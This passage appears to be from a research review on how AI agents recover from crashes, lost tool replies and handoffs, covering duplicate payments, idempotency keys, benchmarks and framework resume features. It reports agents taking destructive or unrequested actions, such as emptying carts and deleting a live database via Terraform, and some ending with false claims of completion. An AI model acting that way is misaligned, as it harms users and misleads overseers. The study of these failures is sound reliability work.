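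An agent's behavior at a single decision can also differ from its behavior over a whole run. In a supporting test, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to retry in all 128 decisions, yet it created duplicates in 65% of LIMBO's late-commit runs. The tasks and settings differ, but an agent that declines to retry at first can still resend the request a few steps later.

### How much does checking help?

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana tested a wrapper that checks whether an action took effect before it allows a retry. They ran one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, 300 times on two tasks. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice.

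At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. Without the wrapper, 96% of invoice-task runs at this level ended in the right state, although about three-quarters contained a duplicate.

The comparison overstates how much the wrapper would help a typical agent, because the researchers told the unwrapped agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Li tried a similar wrapper on four models that were free to check for themselves. For three of them, exactly-once success changed by no more than one percentage point, and for the weakest it rose from 59% to 62%.

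In a smaller comparison, Mansoor and colleagues also tried a version that checked but never retried. It created duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for blind retries. It also completed more tasks, 80% against the full wrapper's 72%. They tested this on one task at one fault level, so the gap between the two versions that checked may be due to chance.

### Some agents leave the action undone

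Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in *AGIBenchmark*. They tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on tasks such as rebooking a train or processing a return. In twelve tasks that required a change, the first attempt to make it returned an unclear status. The change had taken effect in half of the runs.

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Normal reply | 70 of 180 |
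| Unclear reply, change took effect | 67 of 180 |
| Unclear reply, change did not take effect | 14 of 180 |

When the change had already happened, the unclear reply did almost no harm, because an agent could ignore it and continue. When the change had not happened, the completion rate fell from 39% to 8%. In 235 of the 310 runs in which the unclear reply appeared, the agent did not successfully check or retry.

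A test that counted only duplicates would make these agents look safe because they rarely repeat an action. In the billing example, they would often fail to charge B at all. Many of the models struggled with the tasks even when replies were clear, and three of the 15 completed none of the benchmark's 24 tasks under those conditions. The results therefore don't show that stronger models would give up as often.

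### What changes when the agent is killed?

*When to cross the Rubicon* by Mohammadi, Klein, Arora and Bindschaedler (2026), the study that found new keys in 44% of recoveries, comes closer to a real restart because it injects crashes around a tool call. According to a brief summary by Trofimov and Novikov, its 30 live runs showed that there can be duplicates even when success is reported. τ²-bench, an established benchmark for customer-service agents, even accepted a duplicate refund as correct.

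In LIMBO, by contrast, agents replaced an existing key with a new one in only two late-commit retries. The summary of Rubicon doesn't name the models or describe what they could see after the crash, so the two rates are not directly comparable. A likely reason for the gap is that a LIMBO agent can copy the key from its own conversation. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 used the key "lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon" for a post about a software release. A restarted agent that has lost this key would have to recreate it exactly.

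The drop in duplicates from 28% to 4% can therefore be expected after a restart only if the harness has saved the key and the restarted agent uses it. If 44% of retries use a new key, up to 44% of the charges that had already gone through could be made twice.

LIMBO's 0.5% duplicate rate after lost replies is probably too favourable as well, because its agents see a timeout message next to the request they have just sent, which is a strong hint to check whether it worked. If the harness stops before it saves the request, the restarted agent sees neither the request nor the timeout message, and has no more reason to look for a charge to B than it had the first time. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, all the restored agents paid again.

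A restart message could bring back some of that caution, but only the harness can supply one. After a kill, the harness largely determines what the agent knows, so LIMBO's finding that harnesses hardly matter doesn't apply to restarts. Li started every run with an empty harness and never tested how it restored saved work.

Asking for help may also work less well after an agent is killed. LIMBO's operator investigates requests that returned an error, but a killed agent may have received no error and may not know which request to ask about.

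The results on late commits and double delivery carry over more directly, because they depend on what the service does with a request after it leaves the agent. A slow restart could even help. If a request takes effect after 90 seconds and the agent returns after ten minutes, an up-to-date lookup will already show it. An agent restarted within seconds might check too early to see it.

One test that actually killed an agent process supports using keys, although it didn't test a model's judgement. *Nexus* (2026) killed the process just after an outside service had saved the third of six steps, but before the agent could record it. Without a log of completed steps, the new process repeated the earlier ones. A cautious version with a log paused at the third step until someone accepted the risk of a retry. With both a log and a service that recognised repeated keys, all six runs finished without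 a duplicate. The process followed a fixed sequence of steps, so it could send the same key again without remembering or reinventing it.

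## What harm do agents do when they continue from half-finished work?

An agent can do harm even when it could find out exactly which of its actions took effect. Suppose a customer asks an agent to order a kettle for the office. The agent writes a block of code that adds a kettle to the shopping cart, adds the office address to the address book and places the order. The first two steps work, but the order fails because the code uses an expired payment card. The agent gets an error message, but the cart and the address book have already changed. This partial execution resulted from an ordinary mistake in the code, not a crash or a lost reply.

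The agent then corrects the card and tries again:

| Moment | Cart | Saved addresses | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the block | Empty | Home | None |
| After the block fails | 1 kettle | Home, office | None |
| If the agent then only places the order | Empty | Home, office | 1 kettle |
| If the agent runs the whole corrected block | Empty | Home, office, office | 2 kettles |

If all three steps were changes to one database, the program could run them as a transaction. PostgreSQL's *Transactions* explains that if any step in a transaction fails, none of the steps affect the database. If the order failed, the kettle and the new address would not be saved either.

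Cancelling a database transaction doesn't always undo an agent's mistake. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran the same scripted mistakes on four databases. When a script deleted rows inside a transaction and then cancelled it, all four restored the rows. When it deleted a whole table, PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB did not, because they make any open transaction permanent before deleting a table. An agent calling an online shop's tools usually doesn't have even this protection.

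### How often does recovery do harm?

Trofimov and Novikov measured this in recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated environment for testing agents. According to *ProST* (2025), which also used AppWorld, the environment has 750 tasks and imitates nine common applications, including Amazon, Venmo and Gmail. Agents use the applications by writing code.

In 13,988 runs, Trofimov and Novikov found 1,897 blocks of code that failed after at least one call that writes data. In 71% of these cases, the agent's new code made the same calls again. Some repeats do nothing and others are necessary, so this percentage doesn't measure harm.

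To measure harm, they drew a random sample of 200 cases, half from models released before 2025 and half from those released in 2025 or 2026. They replayed the recorded code and copied the databases before the failed block, after it, and at the end of the run. Comparing the copies in order shows what the failed block changed and then what the agent changed afterwards. They checked the agent's later changes against the task.

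The copies confirmed a partial execution in 145 of the 200 cases, and the researchers could judge the outcome in 143 of these. In 30 of the 143, the agent then did something the task did not allow, and the damage was still there at the end.

The raw rate is 21%, but the sample contains too few older models, which produced 1,403 of the 1,917 cases available for sampling. Each sampled case from an older model therefore represents 14.03 cases, and each newer one represents 5.14. The older models did harm in 18 of 61 confirmed cases and the newer ones in 12 of 82, so the weighted rate is

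(18 × 14.03 + 12 × 5.14) / (61 × 14.03 + 82 × 5.14) = 24.6%,

with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

Two language models labelled each of the 200 cases and agreed in 169 of them on whether the agent had done harm. One of the researchers reviewed the resolved disagreements and every harmful case.

The rate applies mainly to shopping, since 136 of the 145 confirmed cases involved the shopping application. This is partly because the copies did not fully cover the file, mail and payment applications. The researchers found another 20 harmful recoveries among the cases without a confirmed partial execution, and 15 of these came after writes to those three applications.

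The lower rate for newer models is weak evidence of progress because 86 of the 100 newer cases came from one configuration of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and only nine of all 200 cases came from models released in 2026. Agents using other models did harm in 19 of 66 confirmed cases, or 29%.

The study also has no comparison group of agents whose code did not fail, so some of the harm may come from ordinary planning mistakes. These agents also kept running after the failure, so they still had the code they had run and the error message.

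### Duplicates, deletions and wrong orders

Trofimov and Novikov distinguish three kinds of harm. *Duplication* is repeating an effect, such as ordering a second kettle. *Destruction* is removing something that existed before the failed block and had nothing to do with the task. For example, the agent might empty the cart to start over and lose a lamp the customer had put there. A *wrong change* is a new action that the task didn't call for, such as ordering everything in the cart, including the lamp.

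| Model | Confirmed cases | Duplication | Destruction | Wrong change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 24 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Four other models | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 143 | 20 | 4 | 6 |

Duplication caused most of the older models' harm, but only four of gpt-oss-20b's 11 harmful recoveries. In three others, gpt-oss-20b emptied a cart that had existed before the run. It also ordered a product nobody had asked for, and saved an address with the text of a message where the street should have been. Because gpt-oss-20b was tested in only one configuration, the study can't show whether the model or its setup caused the difference.

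One duplicated action can lead to further harm. In a case from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), an agent had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. One payment went through despite an error, and the agent sent it again. The duplicate emptied the account, so the agent charged the last payment to the user's card. The task's grader missed the duplicate because it checked only who had received money and whether each payment was $200.

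Deleting a record can be worse than duplicating a payment, which can often be refunded, because the record may have no other copy. *From Trace to Fix* (2026) describes an agent that had to recover six records missing from a database. The only copy was in the database's log, and the agent's first query caused the database to delete that log. The agent didn't try to back up the log until several steps later. None of this produced an error message, and the agent kept rebuilding the log and destroying it again until time ran out.

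Something similar happened to a real website, DataTalks.Club, in February 2026. Its owner was using a coding agent with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a state file listing the ones it manages. According to the infrastructure company Gruntwork, Terraform first ran with the wrong state file, so it treated existing systems as if they still had to be created. While cleaning up duplicate resources, the agent switched to an older state file that listed the real production systems. The owner then let it run Terraform's "destroy" command, believing this would remove only the duplicates.

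The command deleted the live website, including a database with 2.5 years of records and the snapshots meant to back it up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers production setup including its database and snapshots*. The data came back about a day later because Amazon's support team still had an internal snapshot, as Kaya and colleagues note.

### Why counting repeats misses most of the harm

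An obvious safeguard is to watch for repeated calls. Trofimov and Novikov tested a rule that raises an alarm if the agent's next block calls a function that creates or adds something and has already run successfully. About nine in ten alarms were correct.

The whole sample, including cases without a confirmed partial execution, had 51 harmful recoveries. The rule caught 21 of the 28 that involved duplication (75%) but none of the 23 that involved destruction or a wrong change, so it caught only 41% overall. In the newer half of the sample, where duplication was less common, it caught only 15% of harmful recoveries.

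The rule looked only at the first block after the failure and only at functions that had already succeeded, so it missed seven duplications that came later or used another function.

A second test compared the databases instead of the calls, looking for extra identical objects or larger quantities in the cart. It detected even less of the harm (35%) because it also looked only for repeats. A check can detect that the customer never wanted the lamp only if it uses information about the task.

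The agents rarely corrected the damage themselves. In 49 of the 51 harmful recoveries, it was still there at the end.

### Would identifying each action help?

In Trofimov and Novikov's small pilot, letting gpt-oss-20b choose its own idempotency keys did not detectably reduce harm. The researchers also tested whether this was because the model could avoid the keys by calling tools directly.

| Condition | Continuations | With a harmful action |
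|---|---|---|
| No keys | 17 | 6 |
| Keys recorded but not enforced | 17 | 6 or 7 |
| Keys enforced, but direct calls still possible | 17 | 5 |
| Keys enforced and direct calls rejected | 17 | 7 |

When direct tool calls were still allowed, the model used them for 503 of 823 write requests. Rejecting direct calls stopped this completely, and after 14 of the 16 rejections the model made the same call again with a key. Harm did not fall, but the differences were so small that they could easily be due to chance. In the two harmful cases that appeared only under the stricter rule, the model either used a new key for each write or made a mistake that wasn't a repeat.

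Keys computed from the content of each call would have worked better against duplication than against the other kinds of harm. The table shows the number of recoveries, out of the 30 confirmed as harmful, in which such a key would have matched every harmful write under each of three ways of comparing calls.

| What the key compares | Duplication (20) | Destruction (4) | Wrong change (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
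| All arguments exactly | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| All arguments except six options, such as "clear the cart first" | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the target, quantity and amount | 16 | 2 | 0 |

No version could have fully prevented the harm in a recovery that made a wrong change, because the wrong order or record was the first of its kind. In 30 cases, these keys would also have matched writes that the task required, at least 250 in total, all of them calls to two shopping-cart functions. The agent had done no harm in 23 of those cases, so blocking every match could have spoiled recoveries that were going well. These results are only calculated from recorded runs, and an agent might have behaved differently if a call had been blocked.

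### Eight ways a workflow can go wrong

In an earlier paper, Trofimov and Novikov catalogue what can go wrong when an agent changes systems it doesn't control. They compare the effects left on those systems with the outcome of the agent's job as a whole, which either succeeded or was called off.

| Anomaly | Example | What would help prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent pays an invoice twice | The service recognises repeats |
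| Missing committed effect | The agent completes an order without the payment | The service can confirm the outcome |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent refunds a payment that never happened | The agent can confirm the payment before refunding it |
| Uncompensated residue | The agent calls off a trip but cannot cancel the flight | A price quote, a temporary hold or a reliable cancellation |
| Premature externalization | A job offer goes out before approval, which is then denied | A dry run or a temporary hold |
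| Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room whose booking the agent later cancels | The system tracks which actions depend on others |
| Conflicting externalization | Two agents publish incompatible versions of the same document | Something controls the order of their updates |
| Phantom compensation | The agent withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it | The agent controls who sees the offer, and when |

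A workflow can fail even when every call succeeds, so checking each call for errors would not catch the failure. For example, an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed, but they total €1,600. The agent calls off the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the customer has paid €900 for a trip that won't happen. The agent could have avoided the loss by requesting both prices before booking either.

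A restart can lead to the same result. If something kills the agent after it buys the flight, the new process may find that the only available hotel costs €700. It can then neither finish booking the trip within budget nor undo the flight purchase. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no harness can rule this out in general when several irreversible actions go to different services, because a crash between two of them leaves only some of the actions done. To prevent this, the services would have to support a shared commit, in which each first prepares its action and none completes it until all are ready.

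Most tools lack the information an agent would need to avoid these anomalies. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools on public servers that use the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's four standard labels mark a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent or able to affect outside systems, but none covers how to look up an outcome or undo an action. Even these labels were missing from 26% of the tools, and from 47% after excluding one publisher that supplied almost half of the sample. The researchers read only the descriptions, so some tools may be safer than their labels suggest.

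The catalogue deliberately excludes planning errors, such as booking a hotel in the wrong city. It therefore does not cover the destruction and wrong changes in the AppWorld study, and a system that prevented all eight anomalies could still empty a customer's cart.

### When the agent's history doesn't match the world

Some harnesses shorten or tidy the history that a restarted agent receives. One reason to remove old mistakes is that they could mislead the agent. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a harness corrects the history but leaves the mistake itself in place, in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*.

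The experiment used a benchmark in which agents fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right value for each square. It started with 319 unfinished runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value. That value stayed in the grid, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from four versions of the history. The score is the share of the next few unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, that were correct at the end.

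| History given to the new model | Correct squares |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake | 50% |
| Original plus an empty note of matching length | 51% |
| Original plus a note giving the mistake and the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten to show that the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

Both the truthful note and the rewritten history contain the right answer, but the note helped and the rewrite did harm. The model may treat the history as a list of finished work and not return to a square that appears correct, but this would explain at most about a third of the loss, because the rest came from other squares. The note and the rewrite also differed in their apparent source. The note was a message from the user, while the rewritten entry appeared as the agent's own action, and a model may pay more attention to a user.

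Pointing out a mistake may not be enough. In a separate run of the experiment, a note that identified the wrong value without giving the right one made no detectable difference. A note with only the right value raised the score by 12 percentage points. After a crash, a harness often won't have the right value, so many harnesses couldn't provide a note as good as the truthful one.

A second experiment, in AppWorld, came closer to a restart. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent after its first successful change to an application's data, then gave a model the conversation in a new Python session without any of the old variables. They varied whether the change was still in the database and whether the conversation contained a success or failure message for it. The table shows how often the two models completed the task, over 1,040 runs.

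| | Success message | Failure message |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing from the database | 28% | 45% |
| Change present in the database | 49% | 38% |

A false success message lowered the completion rate by 17 percentage points compared with a true failure message, and a false failure message lowered it by 10 points compared with a true success message. The effect of the message clearly depended on the state of the database for seven of the eight models tested. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which often repeated the request in every condition.

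False failure messages also led to duplicate records. In tasks where the change added a new record, Claude Sonnet 5 created an identical second one in 51% of runs with a false failure message, compared with 4% when the message correctly reported success. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 19% and 11%, a difference that may be due to chance. The false message stated that no data had changed, so a vaguer error might cause fewer duplicates.

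The researchers created these mismatches on purpose, but they also occur naturally. In the meal-plan benchmark, agents declared the task finished in 1,074 of 1,350 original runs. In 393 of those, the grid still contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as saved but not as correct.

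## Can a new session or a different agent take over unfinished work?

After a crash, the agent that continues may know nothing about the work so far. This also happens without a crash, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text and long tasks run over several sessions. Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, notes that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". In its approach, the agent in each coding session leaves files for the next. An operator may also switch to a different model because the first one is stuck, unavailable or too expensive.

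A recovery test therefore has to vary both when the old agent stops and what the new one receives. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do this, but most stop the first agent between two finished steps or take over from a failed run, and none focuses on a call still in progress. They test whether an agent can continue another agent's work, but not whether it can handle a call whose outcome is unclear.

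### What an interruption costs

*ContinuityBench* adds interruptions to three existing benchmarks: tau-bench (customer service), AppWorld and TerminalBench (command-line tasks). It runs each task once without interruption, then stops the task at chosen points and resumes from the environment as the first agent left it. The resumed agent gets either a structured summary of the earlier work, that summary plus the full history of actions, or no information about the earlier work.

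With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, average task success fell by about a third, from 41.7% to 28.0%. The summary alone beat the summary plus history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and interruption. The extra history therefore brought no consistent benefit, but this is only weak evidence that the summary alone is better, because if the two were equally good, the summary alone would still win at least 11 of 18 about a quarter of the time.

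*ContinuityBench* names three failure patterns: "conversational frame drift", "recovery churn" and "over-steering from richer context". The names suggest an agent that loses its place in the conversation, one that keeps trying to recover without making progress, and one that follows the inherited history too closely. Pandey and Singh's *ContinuityBench* (2026) is an unrelated benchmark of the same name about switching between model providers.

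### Working out what the last agent did

Even an agent that can finish another agent's task may first have to rediscover what the first one did. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured this extra work on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, started each task. The researchers saved the project files after its first edit to the code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test, if there was one, which gave them 181 handoff points.

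Qwen, Gemma and Devstral models then continued from each point, with only the account of the earlier work varied. The successor received either the files alone or the files with one of three accounts: the full event log, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields such as changed files, latest test result and remaining uncertainty. To measure rediscovery, KC and Budathoki counted "agent events" (the successor's actions and the tool results it received) and the amount of text the successor processed.

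| What the successor received | Qwen: solved, median events | Gemma: solved, median events | Devstral: solved, median events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46%, 99 | 43%, 49 | 34%, 175 |
| Files and event log | 52%, 41 | 49%, 21 | 49%, 73 |
| Files and summary | 51%, 53 | 44%, 33 | 44%, 123 |
| Files and structured note | 51%, 55 | 44%, 39 | 45%, 125 |

Every account of the earlier work saved effort. The event log cut the median number of events by 57% to 59%, the summary by 30% to 46% and the structured note by 20% to 44%. All three cut the total text processed by 42% to 63%, even though the log made the first prompt about nine times as long as a note did. These figures don't include the work of writing the notes.

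The effect on solved tasks was smaller. The log significantly raised the solved rate for all three models, but the notes did so only for Devstral. These rates include 61 of the 181 cases in which Qwen had already fixed the bug and the successor only had to leave the fix alone. Devstral spoiled 14 of those 61 fixes when it had only the files, but between one and four when it also had any account of the earlier work. Among the 110 cases that still needed a fix, the best account raised the solved rate from 14–24% to 24–28%.

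The researchers read some of the runs by hand and found that short notes sometimes left out an exact test command or warning, and that successors sometimes trusted a wrong interpretation instead of checking the files. In full logs, useful evidence was hard to find among earlier failed attempts.

### Inheriting a failed attempt

*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from Letta, a company that builds agents, reports that more information made models worse at taking over failed work. Letta had a weak model, gpt-4o-mini, attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench and kept only the failed runs. Five stronger models then took over and solved 11.2% of the tasks on average, compared with 26.3% on Terminal-Bench from a clean start.

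Starting in the failed run's environment lowered the score. Adding a summary of the failed actions lowered it further, and the full action history gave the worst results. Letta calls this "context pollution". Part of the drop from 26.3% may be because the tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed are probably harder than average, but this would not explain the differences between the three types of handoff.

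The models also ranked differently at recovery than from a clean start. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest score from a clean start, 34.8%, but came third at recovery, where GPT-5 came first despite scoring only 20.2% from a clean start. *Recovery-Bench*, the conference abstract of the same work, treats resistance to a polluted context as a separate measure of performance. The scores are out of date because the models are from 2025, but the test design still works for newer models.

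### When history helps and when it misleads

These two studies may differ because Qwen's partial work was often sound, while every run in Recovery-Bench had failed. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in 58,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They switched from a weaker to a stronger model or the other way round, always kept the edited files, and varied only the history. The model pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

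| | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| No history | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| Weaker model for the whole task | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Stronger model for the whole task | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

Stronger models did better without the history of the weaker model they took over from, while weaker models benefited from a stronger model's history. This experiment doesn't cover the same model continuing its own work, which is what usually happens after an ordinary crash. In *Handoff Debt*, Qwen benefited from its own event log.

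Passing on an agent's history can save work but also mislead the agent that takes over. Runs that switched from Luna to Sol averaged 17 steps with Luna's full history and 25 without it, but the share of tasks solved was 12 percentage points lower with the history. Sol probably skipped some steps that were needed.

For the Claude pair, abandoning Haiku's work and letting Opus start from the original files would have been better. Starting over costs $0.90 per task, including Haiku's wasted effort, and solves 79.2% of tasks, while continuing with the full history costs $1.61 and solves 69.2%. But starting over is only safe if the tester can throw away the earlier work. In the billing example, starting over would charge A again.

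How a harness presents the history may also matter. KC and Budathoki labelled the history as another agent's notes and told the successor to verify it. When Ganz and colleagues passed on the full history, they didn't tell the successor that the model had changed, so it may have treated the old reasoning as its own. Pakhomov and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because a truthful note from the user helped their agents but the same correction written into the agent's own history did not.

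Comparing runs with and without history can't fully explain these results, because a history contains facts the successor would otherwise have to look up, errors it might copy, and a lot of text. A tester could separate these effects by keeping the files and outside systems the same and passing on four histories: a short accurate one, a long accurate one, and a version of each with one known false belief. The three explanations predict different results:

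- If copied errors do the harm, it should appear only with the false histories, mostly in steps that depend on the false belief.
- If length does the harm, the long accurate history should also lower the success rate.
- If history mainly saves work, the accurate versions should reduce the number of lookups and leave the success rate about the same.

### Does the successor repeat finished actions?

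A coding test can't show whether a successor would repeat a payment. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) introduced HSC-Bench, which comes closer. In 300 of its 1,039 tasks, the successor looks for the code relevant to a bug. The other 739 are synthetic tasks in which the successor continues a conversation, a series of tool calls or a report on coding work.

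Six models took over unfinished work using either the end of the old transcript or a structured record of the same length that listed facts, decisions, completed actions and remaining work. Because the lengths matched, any difference in results comes from the content and its presentation. The structured record helped all six models find the relevant code, especially when the end of the transcript no longer mentioned the right files.

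On the other 739 tasks, the structured record raised the share of tasks in which the model met every requirement by 7 to 12 percentage points. But when the researchers also required the reported order status to match, the gain became a loss for five of the six models, although most of these losses could be due to chance.

They tested GPT-5.4 with more kinds of handoff:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks with every requirement met |
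|---|---|
| End of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Narrative summary | 42.8% |
| Structured record | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, supplied by the test | 85.3% |

All six models did better with the full history than with the structured record, whereas in *ContinuityBench* adding history to a summary gave no consistent benefit. Li and colleagues kept only tasks that depend on earlier information, which favours the full history. But even with the full history, GPT-5.4 failed 42% of these tasks. It failed only 15% when given the current state, so much of the difficulty lies in working out what that state is.

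The tool tasks also test whether successors repeat finished actions. In most of them, the first agent had already changed the delivery address on an order. Successors with the structured record reported completed actions more accurately than those with the transcript (87.3% correct compared with 77.3%), but they were no better at avoiding repeats. Where the first agent had made one update, successors repeated it in 18 of 2,172 continuations with the structured record and in 11 with the transcript.

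In 19 tasks, both versions explicitly recorded the update as complete. The successors with the structured record still repeated it in two of 114 continuations. One of those successors, Qwen 3.5 Plus, also never submitted the final report. Setting the same address twice does little harm, but a similar mistake with a payment would charge the customer again. These rates also come from an easy case, because the first agent had seen its update succeed. After a crash, the history may not contain that confirmation.

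### Separating finished work from what remains

A successor can also make the opposite mistake and treat a half-finished task as complete. In *Do Not Restart*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that must pay an invoice and send the receipt. The user confirms invoice INV-42, the payment goes through, and another model takes over. The new model must not pay again or choose another invoice, but it still has to send the receipt.

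Deng and colleagues call this task *residual completion*. A valid continuation must be possible from the current state, preserve confirmed choices and completed effects, and fulfil every remaining obligation. Their system handles a handoff in three stages:

1. It writes a contract that lists the fixed choices, the effects confirmed by receipts, and the obligations that remain. The successor cannot change this contract.
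2. The successor plans the whole remainder of the task, using a copy of the environment where possible.
3. A program checks the plan before anything changes in the real environment. The plan must cover every obligation in the contract and must not repeat or reverse a completed effect. The program then carries it out and checks each result against a new receipt.

A check on individual calls can block a second payment, but it can't detect that the successor's plan omits sending the receipt. Checking the whole plan shows that the step is missing.

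On five benchmarks, GPT-5.4-mini started the tasks and GPT-5.5 took over. The average score was 58.9% when GPT-5.5 simply continued, 62.1% with the contract, 65.4% with the contract and a complete plan, and 70.8% with all three stages. GPT-5.5 scored 69.6% when it did the tasks from the beginning.

The contract's reliability depends on the program that writes it. In an audit, the contract included 62 of the 68 changes that the tasks still required. The request implied the other six without naming the item concerned. Later checks blocked four of the six affected runs, but the other two ended with a false claim of completion.

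Relying on receipts would be a bigger problem after a crash, because the process may stop before saving the reply to a payment request. Without that receipt, a handoff contract that records only confirmed effects as done could list the payment as still to be made. Such a handoff needs a third category for actions whose outcome is unknown.

### Two handoff notes for the same crash

In the billing example, suppose the payment service charges B, but something kills the agent before the harness saves the reply. The harness had saved the request and its idempotency key beforehand. This note would probably cause a duplicate charge:

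> Customer A has paid. Still to do: charge B and C $100 each, open the ticket, and email the finance manager.

The agent might have written this just before charging B, when it was still true. A successor that follows it will charge B again with a new key. The note "the charge to B failed" could be just as harmful, since false failure messages led to duplicate records in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment.

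A safer note has three categories:

> **Done:** A paid $100, and the receipt is on file. Do not charge A again.<br>
> **Unknown:** The harness saved a $100 request for B at 14:05:12, with key invoice-204-B, but no reply. B may already have paid. Resend the saved request unchanged, with the same key.<br>
> **Not started:** The log contains no request for C. Charge C. Once all three payments have receipts, open the ticket and email the finance manager.

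Resending the saved request is safe even if B has already paid, as long as the service still has the key on record. Without a working key, the note should tell the successor to wait long enough for any delayed request to go through, then look up the charge, and to give the case to a person if the outcome is still unclear.

The instruction about what to do next matters because a warning alone may have little effect. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) had 12 models continue from points just after an agent had made a mistake. The models corrected about 2% of the mistakes without help. The rate stayed at 2% when a message told them an earlier action was wrong, and even when it identified the action. It rose to 11% when they also received a description of the damage and guidance on repairing it. Some mistakes were impossible to fix, and undoing damage is harder than avoiding a repeat,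 so the low rates don't apply directly to the billing note.

An agent that has been killed can't write a handoff note, so the harness has to build one from the log. The structured notes in *Handoff Debt* took some fields directly from the logs, and a model wrote the rest. For billing, the completed payments, unanswered requests and keys should all come from the log, because a model could omit one or copy it wrongly. The *Handoff Debt* template has no fields for these because its tasks involved only code.

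### Which tests check side effects?

Most of these studies measure whether the successor solved the task, and not whether it did something twice.

| Study | What determines the score | Checks for repeated or leftover effects |
|---|---|---|
| *ContinuityBench* | The original benchmark's grader | Depends on the benchmark |
| KC and Budathoki | Software tests | No |
| Letta | Whether the task is solved | No |
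| Ganz and colleagues | Software tests | No |
| Li and colleagues | Reports and tool-call records | Yes, for address updates in the tool tasks |
| Deng and colleagues | The original benchmarks' scores | Partly, through the plan check and a small audit |
| Dokme and colleagues | Task success, plus separate checks on the error and on protected data | Yes |

Even a grader that inspects the final database can miss damage. AppWorld's tests check for changes to its databases, but Dokme and colleagues found the original error still in place in 40 of the 84 passing continuations they examined. In some of these runs, the user had still paid twice. *ContinuityBench* uses AppWorld's grader, so some of the runs it counts as successful may contain similar damage.

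## Do agent frameworks and deployments restore interrupted runs as promised?

After a crash, the software around the model determines what a resumed run starts with and which steps it repeats. Developers can leave this to an agent framework's checkpoint and resume functions, and run the agent on a platform such as Docker. The documentation for both describes what should happen after a stop, so researchers can compare that with what actually happens.

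### What the documentation says

According to CrewAI's *Checkpointing*, a failed run can restart from its last checkpoint "without re-running completed work", although CrewAI warns that the feature is still in early release.

LlamaIndex's *durable workflows* gives the example of a run that dies after processing 60 of 100 items. The saved state contains the 60 finished items, and the other 40 are still pending. An item that finishes just before the kill can run again if the program has not yet saved it. The sample code also overwrites a single file at every save, so a kill during a save could damage the only copy.

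Some frameworks save less often. Microsoft says its Agent Framework runs in rounds of one or more steps, called *supersteps*, and creates a checkpoint only when every step in a round has finished. If a round was charging A, B and C and crashed after two charges, the latest checkpoint would predate all three.

### Six properties to test

In *Resume Means Resume*, Sajjad Khan defines six properties that a resume function should have. The billing examples below show what could go wrong without each one.

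| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | A resumed run continues from the last saved state | The run starts the whole batch again |
| Effect exactly-once | No crash, pause or resume makes an effect happen twice | A pays again |
| Fork determinism | If someone returns to a saved question and gives a new answer, the new run follows it | The manager changes "approve" to "reject", and the charge goes through anyway |
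| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save data in the wrong format | A checkpoint contains an empty amount, and nobody gets a warning |
| Consume-once | One approval counts only once | One approval leads to two charges |
| Recovery determinism | The same saved records always lead to the same choice of steps to skip or repeat | Two recoveries from identical records treat A's charge differently |

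A framework that never resumed an interrupted run would have all six properties, because it would never repeat anything. Khan therefore also requires that a resumed run can eventually finish.

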